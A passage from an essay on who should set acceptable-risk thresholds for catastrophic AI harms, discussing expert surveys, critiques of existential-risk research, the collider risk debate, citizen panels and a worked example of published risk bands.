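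The entry requirements probably had a similar effect. To qualify, someone needed two years in a relevant job, such as a post in AI governance, or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Someone who had looked into the dangers of AI, decided they were exaggerated and gone back to designing databases would normally not have qualified. Any field that studies a danger has this problem, because people who doubt the danger have little reason to stay. Companies can have the opposite problem, because people who are very worried about a product may leave.

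These points make the estimates hard to interpret without a comparison group, though they don't show that the estimates are too high. The earlier surveys offer only a rough comparison. Their median forecast for a deadly human-caused outbreak was 0.3% in a single year, or about 1.5% over five. The 21% estimate for cyberattacks and weapons covers many more kinds of attack and can count financial losses instead of deaths. The different definitions could explain much of the gap, and so could the different respondents.

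The published policy advice goes beyond what the experts estimated. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, attributes to the experts the view that such large risks demand stronger controls and that voluntary action by developers needs enforceable rules. Many participants may well believe this, and some said so in their comments, but the survey did not ask which measures would work or what they would cost. It provided estimates of p in the formula, while the advice also depends on C and L. The conclusion is easy to accept here because a 10% chance of a disaster this large would justify expensive safeguards on almost anyone's values, but it would not be easy to accept if the chance were 0.1%.

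### The argument over "Democratising Risk"

The sharpest criticism of value choices in risk assessment concerns the study of existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. In *Democratising Risk*, first circulated in 2021, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argued that a small group's moral views had shaped the field's basic definitions. They called these views the "techno-utopian approach", which combines three beliefs: that humans should use technology to become something better, that a good world contains as much total happiness as possible, and that the distant future matters more than the present.

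Cremer and Kemp's main example was the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk. It includes anything that permanently prevents humanity from reaching its potential, which Bostrom linked to a very high level of technology. Cremer and Kemp pointed out that, under this definition, a peaceful and fair society that lasted a billion years without much new technology would be an existential catastrophe, as would a nuclear war that killed everyone. They doubted that most people would put the two in the same category. In one survey, less than a quarter of philosophers accepted the broad family of moral theories to which this approach belongs.

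Suppose that preventing human extinction would require a sacrifice equal to a billion lives. If only the 8 billion people alive today count, the sacrifice makes sense when the chance of extinction is above 1 ÷ 8, or 12.5%. Cremer and Kemp cited an estimate that 10^16 people could live in the future if humanity stayed on Earth. If all of them count equally, the threshold falls to one in ten million. Two experts with identical views about the danger could therefore differ by a factor of more than a million over when to act, because they disagree about how much future people count.

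Cremer and Kemp traced further effects. Researchers gave priority to dangers for which someone could tell a complete story ending in extinction, so they ranked AI above climate change, even though there was far more evidence about climate change. They tended to treat new technology as unstoppable, so they recommended research into safer AI more often than a ban. Some of the proposed remedies were dangerous. Bostrom had discussed worldwide surveillance, using devices worn by every citizen, as a possible protection against technologies that could destroy civilization. Cremer and Kemp replied that governments have often used emergencies to take powers they did not give back.

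Cremer and Kemp also objected to who was doing the research. The field's main centers were in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and billionaires provided much of the money. They proposed that researchers state their moral assumptions, study the causes of catastrophe separately from the ethics of extinction, and recruit people with different beliefs. Under their proposal, assemblies of ordinary citizens would have to approve policies before governments adopted them.

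The simplest reply from defenders of the field is that one need not be a techno-utopian to want to prevent extinction. A 1% chance of it means 80 million expected deaths among people alive now. In 2023 Elliott Thornley and Carl Shulman argued that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which counts only the present generation, would justify much more government spending on preventing catastrophes. Cremer and Kemp accepted that many moral views condemn extinction. Their complaint applies mainly to the rest of the definition and to extreme sacrifices for the distant future.

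Participants in the later expert survey looked only five years ahead and still ranked weapons and dangerous AI capabilities near the top. This supports the defenders on one point, that serious concern about these dangers doesn't depend on caring about people a million years from now. But the participants ranked the concentration of power there too, which fits Cremer and Kemp's worries about surveillance and emergency rule.

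Another answer is that citizens have blind spots too. Poll results can change with the wording of the question, and voters may neglect people who have no vote. In one British poll, 66% of respondents supported a cut in foreign aid, which mostly benefits people abroad. Future generations cannot vote either. An assembly that hears evidence and has time to think should do better than a poll, but it would still consist of people alive today in particular countries.

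Defenders have also questioned the claim that democratic groups make better judgments. Cremer and Kemp relied partly on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page that a diverse group can solve problems better than a group of the most able individuals. The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that the theorem did not support such a broad conclusion. The forecasting record on AI does not favor lay people either, though it suggests that combining practiced forecasters with specialists may help.

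Finally, if researchers on catastrophic risk stopped advising governments, their influence might not pass to the public. Governments hear from many lobbyists, and AI companies could take the researchers' place. This is a good reason for researchers to keep advising governments, but it has no bearing on whether they should disclose their moral assumptions.

### Whose values should replace the experts'?

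Critics sometimes mistakenly treat an expert judgment as mere opinion once they have shown that it contains values. A doctor who went into cancer research because her father died of the disease can still read a scan correctly. Douglas's 2009 book, *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal*, argues that values may properly influence how much evidence a scientist demands but should never take the place of evidence. An expert can legitimately recommend a safeguard at a probability of 1% because the loss would be terrible, but if she raises her estimate to 5% because she wants the safeguard, she is no longer reporting what she believes.

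Outsiders can sometimes catch the second expert by comparing her forecasts with events, and they can ask her to state the probability and the limit separately. The argument from inductive risk does not show that her 1% estimate is wrong, or that a member of the public would have made a better one.

The argument also doesn't establish which values would be better. Kasirzadeh wanted international working groups of AI researchers, ethicists, economists, policymakers and other specialists to justify the thresholds for deaths and damage. Cremer and Kemp wanted assemblies of ordinary citizens. Rudner hoped for a science of ethics, which he thought would take generations to establish. They all objected to hidden value judgments, but an economist, a randomly chosen citizen and a moral scientist would probably set different limits. Choosing among them requires a further argument about who has the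 right to impose risks on whom.

The expert survey suggests that value choices may enter when experts assign responsibility for AI harms. Its participants judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable to nearly all of the 24 harms, and gave developers and governments the main responsibility for preventing them. One participant wrote that assigning responsibility to the people affected "risks reinforcing harm by misplacing accountability". That is a sensible view of who should do the work of prevention, but it does not follow that the people affected should have no say in how safe AI must be. The survey did not include a question about who should decide that.

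Experts can make it easier for readers to replace the experts' value judgments with their own. Saeri and colleagues published their data, including how each expert divided the 100 points among the five levels. A reader who thinks that hundreds of thousands of deaths are a catastrophe can add the points for "severe" to those for "catastrophic" and get a new ranking. A reader who prefers California's line of 50 deaths cannot do this precisely, because the survey put 1 to 99 deaths in one level. AI companies could let outsiders apply their own thresholds by publishing the estimated chance of harm at several sizes, such as 50, 1,000 and 100,000 deaths, instead of only stating whether a model is above or below one threshold.

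## Can the public set priorities without seeing hazardous details?

Even if AI companies published the chances of harms of several sizes, somebody would have to decide which chances are too high. Supporters of public participation say citizens can decide this without learning how to make a virus. They are right only if priorities can be set separately from the technical work.

### Ends for citizens, means for experts

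The political philosopher Thomas Christiano argued in *The Rule of the Many* (1996) that citizens of a modern democracy should choose their society's aims, while politicians, officials and experts work out how to achieve them. Citizens don't have time to master every area of policy, but they can still be in charge, much as passengers can decide where a ship goes without knowing how to navigate. In AI, citizens could set a limit on the yearly chance of an AI-assisted epidemic, and officials and experts could decide which questions a chatbot should refuse in order to stay below it.

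A specialist might reply that she would choose better aims than the passengers. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund accepted that some people may know better than others what a government ought to do, but he denied that this entitles them to rule. He called inferring authority from expertise the "expert/boss fallacy". For example, a dietitian may be right about what her neighbor should eat, but that doesn't give her the right to decide his meals.

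Estlund thought that political authority needs a justification that all reasonable people could accept. Nearly everyone agrees that virologists know more than other people about viruses, but there is no such agreement about who knows best how much danger a society should live with. His argument therefore doesn't challenge a virologist's estimate of a risk, but it does challenge her authority to decide that everyone else must bear it.

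Some engineers have made a similar distinction. Chauncey Starr helped develop the first atomic bombs, worked on commercial nuclear power and became one of the founders of risk analysis. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) uses his views to criticize the AI industry. According to the paper, Starr thought that a technologist's role in a democracy ends once he has quantified the risk, and that letting technical experts make the decision as well is a sign of autocracy.

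Starr also compared an accident that disables one person for a year with one that disables 365 people for a day each. Both cause 365 days of disability. Someone who cares only about the total will think the accidents equally bad, but someone who thinks each further day is harder on the same person will think the first one worse. Engineers can count the days, but no measurement can show which view is right.

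Khlaaf and Myers West write mainly about military AI, and they sometimes overstate their case. They claim that only AI technologists are trying to set the limits for AI risk, although California's legislators wrote their own definition of catastrophic risk into law. But the same law lets each developer choose its own thresholds, so the complaint is partly fair. They also dismiss existential risk from AI as speculative, which is a judgment about likelihood, the kind Starr left to technologists.

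Starr went beyond measuring risk when he recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. His reason was that people routinely accept risks of that size in daily life. But people who drive to work accept a risk in return for getting there, which doesn't show they would accept the same risk from a reactor.

### How physicists judged their own experiment

A dispute over a particle collider shows what can go wrong when the same people measure a risk and call it acceptable. Kent (2003), a theoretical physicist, examined the case in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*. He had criticized his colleagues' reasoning while it was still under discussion.

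Around 2000, Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State was preparing to collide gold nuclei at very high energies. Some people worried that this might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would turn ordinary matter into more of itself until it had consumed the Earth. Two groups of physicists found strong theoretical reasons to think this could not happen, and used astronomical evidence to calculate an upper limit on the probability. Similar collisions happen naturally in space, so if they were dangerous, the Moon would probably not have survived and more stars would have exploded.

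One group put the chance of catastrophe below 1 in 50 million over the collider's planned ten years and called this limit safe. Kent multiplied it by the 6 billion people then alive:

0.00000002 × 6,000,000,000 = 120

If the true probability were as high as the limit, the experiment would cause 120 deaths on average. The true probability might be far lower, or zero, but the limit alone was less reassuring than the physicists suggested. The other group had first said that limits of about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". By the same calculation, a limit of 1 in 10,000 allows up to 600,000 expected deaths.

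After Kent objected, the second group removed the reassuring phrases and wrote that it would not try to decide what limit was acceptable. Starr thought technologists should stop at that point. But as Kent understood it, the US government had already authorized the experiment based partly on the first version, and he knew of no attempt to seek approval again.

Kent objected to the arithmetic and also to the fact that physicists and administrators had set the standard without professional risk analysts or representatives of the public. He calculated that a limit consistent with existing policy on radiation would be about 1 in a million billion per year, roughly two million times stricter than the one the first group had called safe. Such a strict limit might prevent much harmless research, because scientists can rarely prove that a risk is that small. Physics cannot determine whether the research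 is worth the remaining doubt.

Scientists have set such limits privately before. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said he would have stopped the first atomic bomb tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had been above three in a million. With about 2.3 billion people alive at the time, that limit allowed about 7,000 expected deaths. Hans Bethe, who worked on the bomb, thought Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that the true risk was far smaller.

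Kent recommended that people agree on acceptable limits well before anyone proposes a risky experiment, and that the debate include experts with no stake in the experiment. The Earth's survival after the collider ran does not show that 1 in 50 million was a good limit. Kent needed only the published figures and some multiplication to criticize it.

### A procedure with experts in the middle

Christiano's division of labor leaves open how to organize a decision. The social scientists Ortwin Renn and Thomas Webler, with several colleagues, proposed a three-step procedure for this in 1993.

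1. Interested groups say what they care about, and the organizers turn their concerns into a list of criteria.
2. Experts estimate how each option would perform on each criterion.
3. Randomly chosen citizens decide how much each criterion matters, compare the options and make a recommendation.

Renn and his colleagues used versions of this procedure for energy policy in West Germany and for sewage sludge in New Jersey. The citizens in the third step know the expected effects of each option before they choose, whereas passengers naming a destination might not.

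Nobody appears to have tried the whole procedure on a catastrophic AI hazard, but it might work like this. A regulator could ask hospitals, teachers, farmers, AI companies and other groups what they hope and fear a new AI model will do. It could then choose 100 citizens at random and ask them to set a limit on the chance that AI will help cause an event that kills more than 1,000 people.

The panel accepts an extra chance of 1 in 1,000 a year from all advanced models together. The country expects to have ten such models, so each may add 1 in 10,000, or 100 in a million. The panel also ranks three kinds of harm, with epidemics first because they spread to people who have no way to avoid them, then attacks on power and water supplies, then chemical releases. Because epidemics rank first, the panel limits their share to half of each model's limit.

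Specialists then work in private. They find two routes by which the model could help cause an epidemic, with chances of 120 and 30 in a million a year. Two routes to an attack on power or water have chances of 15 and 4 in a million, and the only route to a chemical release has a chance of 6 in a million. They add up the chances for each kind of harm and place the sum in a band. "Low" means less than a tenth of the limit, "middle" means between a tenth of the limit and the limit itself, and "over" means above the limit. They then repeat the exercise with a countermeasure that gives detailed biology help only to researchers whose identity the company has checked.

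| Kind of harm | Limit (per million per year) | Private estimate | Published band | Private estimate with countermeasure | Published band with countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic | 50 | 150 | Over | 35 | Middle |
| Attack on power or water | 100 | 19 | Middle | 19 | Middle |
| Chemical release | 100 | 6 | Low | 6 | Low |
| All three | 100 | 175 | Over | 60 | Middle |

The regulator publishes the limits, the bands, the type of countermeasure ("restricted access") and its decision that the company may release the model once the countermeasure is in place. The two columns of private estimates and the routes behind them stay secret.

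The specialists have to add up the chances of all the routes before they assign a band. If the two epidemic routes had chances of 40 and 30 in a million, each would be under the limit of 50, but together they would exceed it. American regulators of rocket launches faced the same problem. They once set separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic gas and blast, and later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*).

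The next table shows what the panel in the example had to learn.

| The panel needed to know | The panel did not need to know |
|---|---|
| How many people each kind of event could kill, and whether it could spread | Which pathogen or chemical an attacker would use |
| Who would benefit from the model, and what a delay would cost them | Which of the model's answers would help an attacker |
| How far wrong the specialists' estimates might be | Where attackers usually fail |
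| What each type of countermeasure would cost, and who would bear it | How the countermeasure detects misuse, and how someone might evade it |

An attacker could learn something even from the published column. If the regulator had named the countermeasure as "stricter checks on DNA orders", an attacker would have learned that the route depends on ordering DNA. If the regulator put a model already on sale in the "over" band, an attacker would know which model to use, so the regulator would have to delay publication until the company had fixed the problem. The bands are also crude. "Middle" covers everything from a tenth of the limit to the whole of it, so the public could not tell whether next year's model was nine times as dangerous as this one.

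The uncertainty of the estimates matters most. If the specialists' figures were three times too low, the real total after the countermeasure would be 180 in a million and the verdict would be wrong. The panel could not discover this error, although a cleared reviewer might. But the panel could choose how cautious to be, for instance by requiring the specialists to compare a pessimistic estimate, instead of their best guess, with the limit. That is a choice about which mistakes are worse, so whoever sets the limit should make it.

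### What Americans ranked highest in 2023

In the best-known attempt to let the public set priorities for an AI developer, the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project recruited 1,000 Americans who matched the national population by age, gender, income and region (*Participatory AI Risk Prioritization*, 2023). The exercise ran for two weeks in June 2023, and OpenAI agreed in advance to consider the results and respond to them.

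Participants chose the statement they preferred from pairs about how to make AI safe. Staff had written 92 of the 136 statements, and participants added the other 44. Each statement received a score based on how often it won. The top one, with 67, was that people should fully understand what AI systems are and how they work, because relying too much on something they don't understand is "a huge concern". A call for sufficient regulation came second, with 66. The lowest-ranked statement was that regulations should be dropped and AI allowed to "run wild".

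Staff sorted the statements into 15 categories. The top three were about how to manage risks: oversight, understanding and governance. The highest category about a particular kind of risk was misuse, which ranked fourth. It included hacking and biological weapons along with scams and disinformation. "Advanced AI", which included systems taking over, ranked sixth.

Participants could do all this without seeing any hazardous information. They could say they wanted outsiders to oversee an AI system without knowing how it might help with a weapon. But they received no briefing and did not discuss the statements with one another, so the results show people's first reactions. The result for each category is an average, taken over 32 statements for governance but only five for oversight.

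Participants put overreliance at the top, while the 272 experts surveyed in 2025 ranked it twentieth of 24 harms by severity. The two groups answered different questions, and the experts were forecasting harm by 2030, so this does not show that either group was wrong. A person may reasonably worry more about a moderate harm that she already notices in herself than about a severe one that seems remote. At a meeting with OpenAI, one participant who used ChatGPT every day said that GPS had made people stop memorizing routes and that she saw herself "falling into that same trap".

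OpenAI sent the poll to some ChatGPT users and met six of the participants. In its published response, it agreed that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation and clearer explanation. The rest of the response mostly described work it was already doing, such as grants to ten teams for experiments in public input. OpenAI did not adopt a limit on any risk or set a date for carrying out any recommendation. Its April 2025 safety framework does not track overreliance, and the framework's five criteria probably exclude it, because the harm is gradual and people can often reverse it.

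The Collective Intelligence Project wanted to learn from the exercise which dangers AI companies should test for, but people cared most about who would be watching the companies. A company can respond to concern about a particular danger by writing a new test, but responding to concern about oversight means giving someone else power over it, which is much harder for a company to agree to.

### Who should set the limits?

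Experts on AI policy mostly oppose leaving the limits to companies. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 experts, of whom 166 took part in the autumn of 2024. The survey asked participants to rate 98 statements from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement).

| Who should set thresholds? | Average response |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
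| AI companies now, governments later | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Panels of stakeholders | 1.08 |

The first of these was the least popular of all 98 statements. Respondents also agreed strongly that conflicts of interest can affect how thresholds are set (1.54). But the panels they favored included governments, companies, academics, civil society groups and affected people, rather than randomly chosen citizens.

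Respondents rated input from the general public at 0.66, below input from the people most affected (1.04) and even from AI companies (1.12). Some warned that the public often lacks the technical knowledge to contribute. That objection is stronger for limits on the computing power used to train a model, where citizens have little to add, than for limits on acceptable risk, where they have much more. The survey covered both kinds of limit, but its question about public input did not separate them.

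Schuett and colleagues also ran an online consultation open to anyone. Only 45 people took part, and at least three of them had also answered the expert survey. One question was how far limits on computing power are "appropriate to mitigate risks from advanced AI systems". Open invitations to answer such questions mostly attract people who already follow the subject, which is why citizens' assemblies choose members at random.

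Koessler and colleagues concluded that regulators are "the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds". Setting a threshold means deciding how to weigh harms against benefits, how much to spend on prevention and how cautious to be when the evidence is poor. Companies now settle these questions implicitly each time they release a model. Koessler and colleagues recommended that companies experiment with thresholds in the meantime, but that nobody treat one as an automatic rule until risk estimates become more reliable.

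Regulators in other industries state such limits in plain terms. British nuclear regulators consider a member of the public's risk of death unacceptable if it is above 1 in 10,000 a year, and broadly acceptable if it is below 1 in a million a year. American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons. Citizens could propose that kind of priority without knowing anything about pipelines. Koessler and colleagues noted that regulators can consult the public when they set limits, as American nuclear regulators did in the 1980s.

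AI developers have shown little interest in doing the same. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded twelve companies' published policies, partly on whether they sought outside advice or public input on how much risk to accept. None described a process for setting that level, and nearly all scored zero for seeking guidance. Google DeepMind received 10% for mentioning relevant research and information from industry forums. The graders assessed only what the companies had written down, so some may consult more widely than their documents suggest. OpenAI, for example, had taken part in the 2023 exercise but earned no credit for public input in its framework, and a company that consults the public in one project can still set its safety limits separately.

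### When the ends depend on the means

Critics of Christiano's division of labor point out that people can't choose sensible aims without knowing what they would have to give up for them. Passengers might choose another destination if they knew about a storm on the way. In the invented example, restricted access brought the total chance down to 60 in a million. Suppose the panel wanted 10 in a million, and the company could achieve this only by refusing all biology questions, including those from students and nurses. Many members might then prefer the looser limit.

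Choosing how to reduce a hazard also involves value judgments. Restricting access requires someone to decide who counts as a genuine researcher. A professor at a famous university will pass easily, but a scientist at a small clinic in a poor country may not. Two countermeasures could also reduce the danger equally but burden different people, and a virologist has no special authority to choose between them.

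Both points are good reasons to reject a strict version of the division, in which citizens set a number and have no further role. They are weaker against Renn and Webler's procedure, because citizens learn about the options and their side effects before making a recommendation. The specialists in the example could return to the panel with three packages of countermeasures, say how much each would reduce the risk and who would bear the cost, and let the panel revise its limit, all without naming a pathogen.

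Sometimes a dangerous detail does affect priorities. If the most likely epidemic would mainly kill young children, some panel members would want a stricter limit, but telling them so would narrow the list of possible diseases. The panel could decide in advance how much stricter the limit should be for a disease of that kind, and the specialists would then apply the rule without revealing whether it had made any difference. The panel would have to spend time on cases that may never arise, and nobody can foresee every detail that would matter.

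### Who writes the briefing?

A panel that can't inspect the evidence depends heavily on the people who describe it. The collider physicists said their limit on the risk made it safe to run the machine for 500 million years. Kent said the same limit allowed 120 expected deaths in ten years. A panel that heard only the first description would probably have approved the experiment. That description was also mistaken, because the limit was consistent with a high chance of destroying the Earth over 500 million years.

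People can also choose differently when the same options are described in different but accurate ways. In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to choose between two programs against a disease expected to kill 600 people. 72% chose the first program over a gamble when told it would save 200 people for certain, but 22% chose it when told that 400 people would die. Wording also affected experts in a 1982 study of lung cancer treatments, where doctors were more likely to prefer surgery when they saw survival rates than when they saw the matching death rates.

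The 2023 exercise gives mixed evidence about how much organizers control the outcome. Staff wrote two-thirds of the statements, but participants wrote all of the top five, which suggests people were not simply choosing from the staff's agenda. But staff removed statements they thought nobody could act on, such as "We(humankind) should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL." Some participants may have preferred that option to regulation, and we can't tell from the results how many.

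Organizers can reduce the problem by having experts who disagree brief the panel together, publishing the briefing materials and letting members call their own witnesses. They can also measure it by having different teams brief two panels and comparing the limits the panels set. If the limits are 100 and 80 in a million, the choice of team made little difference, but if they are 100 and 2, it made a large one, and the regulator should find out why before relying on either.

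Specialists who want a particular model released or blocked could exaggerate or play down the secret part of the evidence, so the panel should set its limit before anyone estimates the danger from that model, as Kent recommended for physics experiments. Members would still need to know in general what countermeasures exist and what they cost, but not which ones this model will need.

### Everyday harms and rare catastrophes

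Specialists may also fear that the public will neglect catastrophes. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Respondents saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups of respondents.

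Trippenbach and colleagues studied which messages would lead people to act, for instance by signing a petition. Someone can think that extinction would be the worst possible outcome and still sign only the petition about her child's school. The researchers cite polls in which about 60% of people worry about losing control of AI. They want to reduce catastrophic risk too, and they studied everyday concerns because they thought these would build support for regulation. Their results are good evidence about campaigning, but they don't show how a panel would rank harms after several days of briefing.

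The 2023 exercise points the other way. Misuse ranked first and advanced AI third among the specific kinds of risk. The participants were also Americans, but they were choosing what would make AI safe rather than what would move them to act.

A panel can also protect against rare disasters without ranking them first. In the invented example, the limit on epidemics would apply even if the panel thought unemployment was more urgent. Employment programs and epidemic prevention would still compete for money and staff, and a government might spend too little on checking compliance with the limit because few voters asked about it.

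A panel can sometimes be right to put everyday harms first. If an epidemic that would kill 100,000 people has a 50 in a million chance of happening each year, it causes five deaths a year on average. If chatbots contributed to 200 suicides a year, that would be 40 times as many deaths, and a panel could reasonably deal with the suicides first. But an equally likely epidemic that would kill 10 million people would cause 500 deaths a year on average, more than the suicides. Specialists should therefore tell the panel about the worst plausible outcome as well as the typical one.

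If a well-informed panel cared less about catastrophes than the specialists did, the specialists could argue with it in public, but under Christiano's account they could not overrule it. A legislature could still protect people with no place on the panel, such as future generations, by setting a minimum standard that no panel may relax.

### Advice that nobody has to follow

Critics of public consultation often say it changes nothing, and the 2023 exercise gives them some support. OpenAI kept its promise to consider the results, but that promise did not require it to change its limits. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) offers a scale for judging how much power such a process has.

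| Level | What the public process does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing; the company or government decides alone |
| 1 | Informs the decision |
| 2 | Writes a decision that takes effect unless the authority vetoes or changes it by a rule fixed in advance |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision |
| 4 | Starts automatically when a set condition occurs, and binds |
| 5 | Also decides when and how to use such processes |

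The 2023 exercise was at level 1. Most experiments by AI companies have been at about that level, including one in which Anthropic asked a group of Americans to write principles for an AI model. The company trained a research model on the principles and later used one of them in training a model it released.

Higher levels are not always better, because making a decision binding can lock in a bad choice if the participants were poorly informed or unrepresentative, as Ovadya and colleagues warn. A vote by 1,000 people with no briefing would be a poor basis for a binding limit on biological risk. A panel that had heard several days of evidence from opposing experts would have a better claim to set one, and its decision could bind for a fixed period, such as two years.

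If expertise does not entitle a virologist to command everyone else, being chosen by lottery does not obviously entitle a panel of 100 citizens to do so either. The philosopher Cristina Lafont makes this argument in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), objecting that people outside a citizens' panel would have to defer blindly to its conclusions. Voters also can't remove the panel's members at the next election, which is a reason for the panel to recommend a limit and for an elected government, or a regulator answerable to one, to adopt it.

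Level 2 would suit that arrangement. The panel's limit would take effect after, say, three months unless the regulator published its reasons for changing it. The regulator could correct a serious mistake but could not ignore the result, and voters could judge its reasons.

A binding limit would still do little if the developer supplied the estimates. In the example, a company could meet the limit by reporting a route's chance as 12 in a million instead of 120, and the public would see only a lower band. Koessler and colleagues suggested bringing in outside assessors and asking different people to estimate different stages of an attack, so that no one person could easily skew the total. A government would need the power to send these assessors into the companies.
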